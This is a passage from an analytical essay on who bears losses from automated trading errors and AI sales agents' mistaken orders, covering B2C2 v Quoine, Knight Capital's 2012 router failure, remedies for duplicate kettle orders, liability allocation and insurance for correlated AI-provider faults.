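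That price was about 10 bitcoin per ether, 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set it as a fallback for when the software had too little market data. In 15 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, worth more than $3.5 million at the time. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website that mentioned cancelling trades at aberrant prices, but the courts found that the notice was not part of the contract.

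Quoine also argued that the sales were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. No one at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had not designed the fallback price to exploit a buyer's mistake or known that only a mistaken buyer would pay it. The majority also thought the buyers were wrong about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the sales. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had breached its own contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

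B2C2 did not win on everything. The trial judge had also held Quoine liable for breach of trust because it held customers' coins in trust, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding. The judge had refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, whose price had since risen steeply, and had left damages to be assessed later.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the reversal stand. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and concluded that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once. His approach is closer to UNCITRAL's optional article, which also covers what a party should have known.

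The majority's approach is hard to apply to language-model agents. B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so the court could examine a choice its programmer had made. But nobody at the kettle manufacturer wrote a rule accepting ten identical orders. A court could instead ask what the people who configured the sales agent knew, but then a company that had never thought about duplicate orders might do better than one that had. Mance's question avoids this problem, but it makes the result less predictable for traders who need to know quickly whether a deal is final.

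### Knight Capital and the trades that stood

Quoine's contract had no effective rule for cancelling bad trades. American stock exchanges had one on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in an order against the firm in October 2013.

Knight used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a marker that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. It had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete.

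On 1 August, the eighth server read the marker the old way and started Power Peg. Without the counter, the function kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

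The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30% from a reference level. The other trades stood, although everyone soon knew that a software fault had caused them. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

This was harsh on Knight but gave thousands of other traders certainty. A trader who bought shares from Knight at 9:40 and sold them at 9:50 didn't have to unwind either deal. The exchanges had also set their threshold beforehand, whereas in the Flash Crash they chose one afterwards.

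A marketplace for agents could adopt a similar rule. UNCITRAL's optional article leaves such agreements in place, and its guide gives as an example the rules trading platforms use to reverse erroneous transactions. But a price threshold would not have caught the kettle orders, which were all at the normal $18. The marketplace would need a rule about repetition, for instance that a buyer has until 9 a.m. to cancel identical orders placed overnight.

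### Four ways to undo the kettle orders

The kettle companies could undo the nine unwanted orders in several ways.

| Method | How it works here | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation before shipment | The manufacturer agrees to drop the orders | Steel, an idle production line and trucks without loads |
| Cooling-off period | Orders stay provisional for 12 hours, and the manufacturer buys nothing until then | A delay for every genuine order |
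| Escrow | A neutral company holds the payment until a person at the retailer confirms the order | Everything the manufacturer has already spent |
| Compensating transaction | The manufacturer delivers the kettles and then buys them back | Transport in both directions and a lower price |

The buyer can cancel only if the contract allows it or the manufacturer agrees. The manufacturer might agree in order to keep a good customer, but it will want its costs back.

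A cooling-off period avoids most of those costs. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but companies buying from each other generally have no such right and would have to write it into the contract. The manufacturer's software also has to wait until the period ends before acting on the order. If the sales agent books trucks during the 12 hours, the retailer can still withdraw, but the carrier will already have turned down other work.

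Escrow protects the retailer's money, but it has no effect on steel, trucks or production time. It would stop a false loading report from releasing payment, as long as the escrow company waits for a person to confirm the report. It is also fairly cheap. If the manufacturer borrows at 8% a year, waiting 20 days for $36,000 costs it about $158.

The idea of a compensating transaction comes from database engineering, where a program that can't erase a completed step performs another to offset it. If the manufacturer buys back 18,000 kettles at $15 each, the retailer loses $54,000, and moving 18 truckloads there and back at $1,000 a truck each way adds $36,000. No compensating transaction works for leaked data. Ordinary software should also cap refunds, since an agent that can place an order ten times by mistake could do the same with a refund.

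All of these methods become less effective as time passes. If the retailer has resold some of the kettles to a hotel chain that didn't know about the dispute, American commercial law generally lets the hotel chain keep them, even if the retailer's purchase was open to challenge.

### What reversal costs companies further along

Suppose the manufacturer agrees at 9 a.m. to cancel all nine orders. It loses $18,000 on the steel and the idle production line. It also pays the carrier $3,600 in cancellation fees, at $200 for each of 18 trucks. The carrier had turned down other customers and loses $6,000 of work, so it is still $2,400 short after the fees. The pharmacy wholesaler, whose load stayed in the yard, has paid $4,000 for an emergency courier.

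The retailer is no longer bound by $324,000 of orders, but three other companies have lost a total of $28,000. If the retailer reimburses the manufacturer's $21,600, the carrier and the wholesaler are still left with $6,400 of losses. Neither has a contract with the retailer, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The wholesaler's best claim is probably against the carrier, though the carrier's terms may limit what it pays for delays.

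A legal right to reject unexpected orders could make this worse. If the law released the retailer from the orders, the manufacturer might lose its claim for the $21,600, but its truck bookings would still be valid because the carrier had no reason to suspect a mistake. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner point out that their draft terms on attribution don't change the position of third parties.

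The kettle companies could instead charge for cancellations. The retailer could cancel any order within 12 hours by paying the costs the order had already caused further along the chain, up to an agreed share of the order's value. With a 20% cap, cancelling nine orders would cost the retailer at most $64,800. The manufacturer would have to collect the carrier's and wholesaler's claims and pass them on, and it would need good records to show which order caused which costs.

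### Who should bear the loss

The retailer may be bound to the manufacturer and still recover money from somebody else. The UNCITRAL Model Law leaves open any claim a user has against the company that supplied its automated system. Lawyers and policymakers can therefore argue that the final loss should fall on the platform, the model supplier or the company that deployed the agent.

The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it controls the agent and benefits from it. The retailer let its agent order at night, chose the limits and saved money on human buyers. If it pays for the agent's mistakes, it has a reason to install a daily cap. The rule is also simple for suppliers, who can claim from their customer without finding out which model it used. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the principle that a company using an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output.

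This argument is weaker in shared and open environments, where, as Reid and colleagues point out, more of the controls are outside the retailer's control. A small retailer might also go bankrupt before paying everyone.

A platform sees more of the traffic, can require caps and can spread losses across its members through fees. Card networks already do something similar when they let customers dispute payments. The platform Quoine paid for its own failure, which started with passwords it had neglected. But an open environment has no platform to sue, and where there is a marketplace, it can't see what the head of buying told her agent. If it had to pay for every bad order, it would probably exclude small companies or hold up unusual purchases.

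The case for making the model supplier pay is strongest when one defect affects many companies. If an update makes a model confuse days with months, 300 retailers can't each repair it, and only the supplier could have tested it before release. But in the ten kettle orders, the model responded sensibly to a false number, so there would be little reason to charge its supplier. A supplier that had to pay for all such losses would raise its prices, and careful companies would then help cover losses caused by careless ones.

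Contracts often limit such claims anyway. If a supplier caps its liability at a year's fees, for example, a retailer that paid $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and damaged property, so it does not cover a company's losses on unwanted kettles.

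It seems most sensible to make the deployer pay its counterparties first and then let it recover the money from whoever caused the fault. The manufacturer and the carrier can't easily find out whether a database, a marketplace or a model caused it, and they shouldn't have to wait for the answer. They would still go unpaid if the deployer went bankrupt, so a shared framework could require members to carry insurance.

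### Insuring many linked claims

Insurers can cover frequent losses as long as most of them are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and the total will usually be within $2 million of that. If all the companies use one model and a single fault hits them all once in a hundred years, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes the whole $1 billion in the year of the fault and nothing in the others.

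As insurers entered 2026, their main worry was that one AI provider's mistake could cause losses at many companies. In November 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but could not afford a provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The newspaper also reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

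Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add the data company Verisk's standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The exclusions are optional, and these policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so they were unlikely to cover surplus kettles even without the exclusions. Cyber and professional liability policies matter more for the kettle companies. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, but a retailer would have to check that it includes valid orders placed by mistake, since there was no hack or software crash.

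The retailer should also check how its insurance policy counts events. Suppose each of the nine unwanted orders costs the retailer $20,000 after resale, and the retailer must pay the first $25,000 of each event itself. If the insurer treats the orders as nine events, the insurer pays nothing. If it treats them as one event with a single cause, it pays $155,000. The same clause could work against policyholders if a fault at a model supplier leads to thousands of claims, because an insurer that treats them as one event may apply a single limit to all of them.

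An insurer also needs to know how its customers are connected. It could ask each customer which models, marketplaces and payment providers its agents use, then limit how many policies depend on any one of these, which would help reduce its losses from a bad update. For a cascade, it would also need to know who trades with whom, because the retailer, the manufacturer and the carrier could use three different models and still all claim for losses from the same night.
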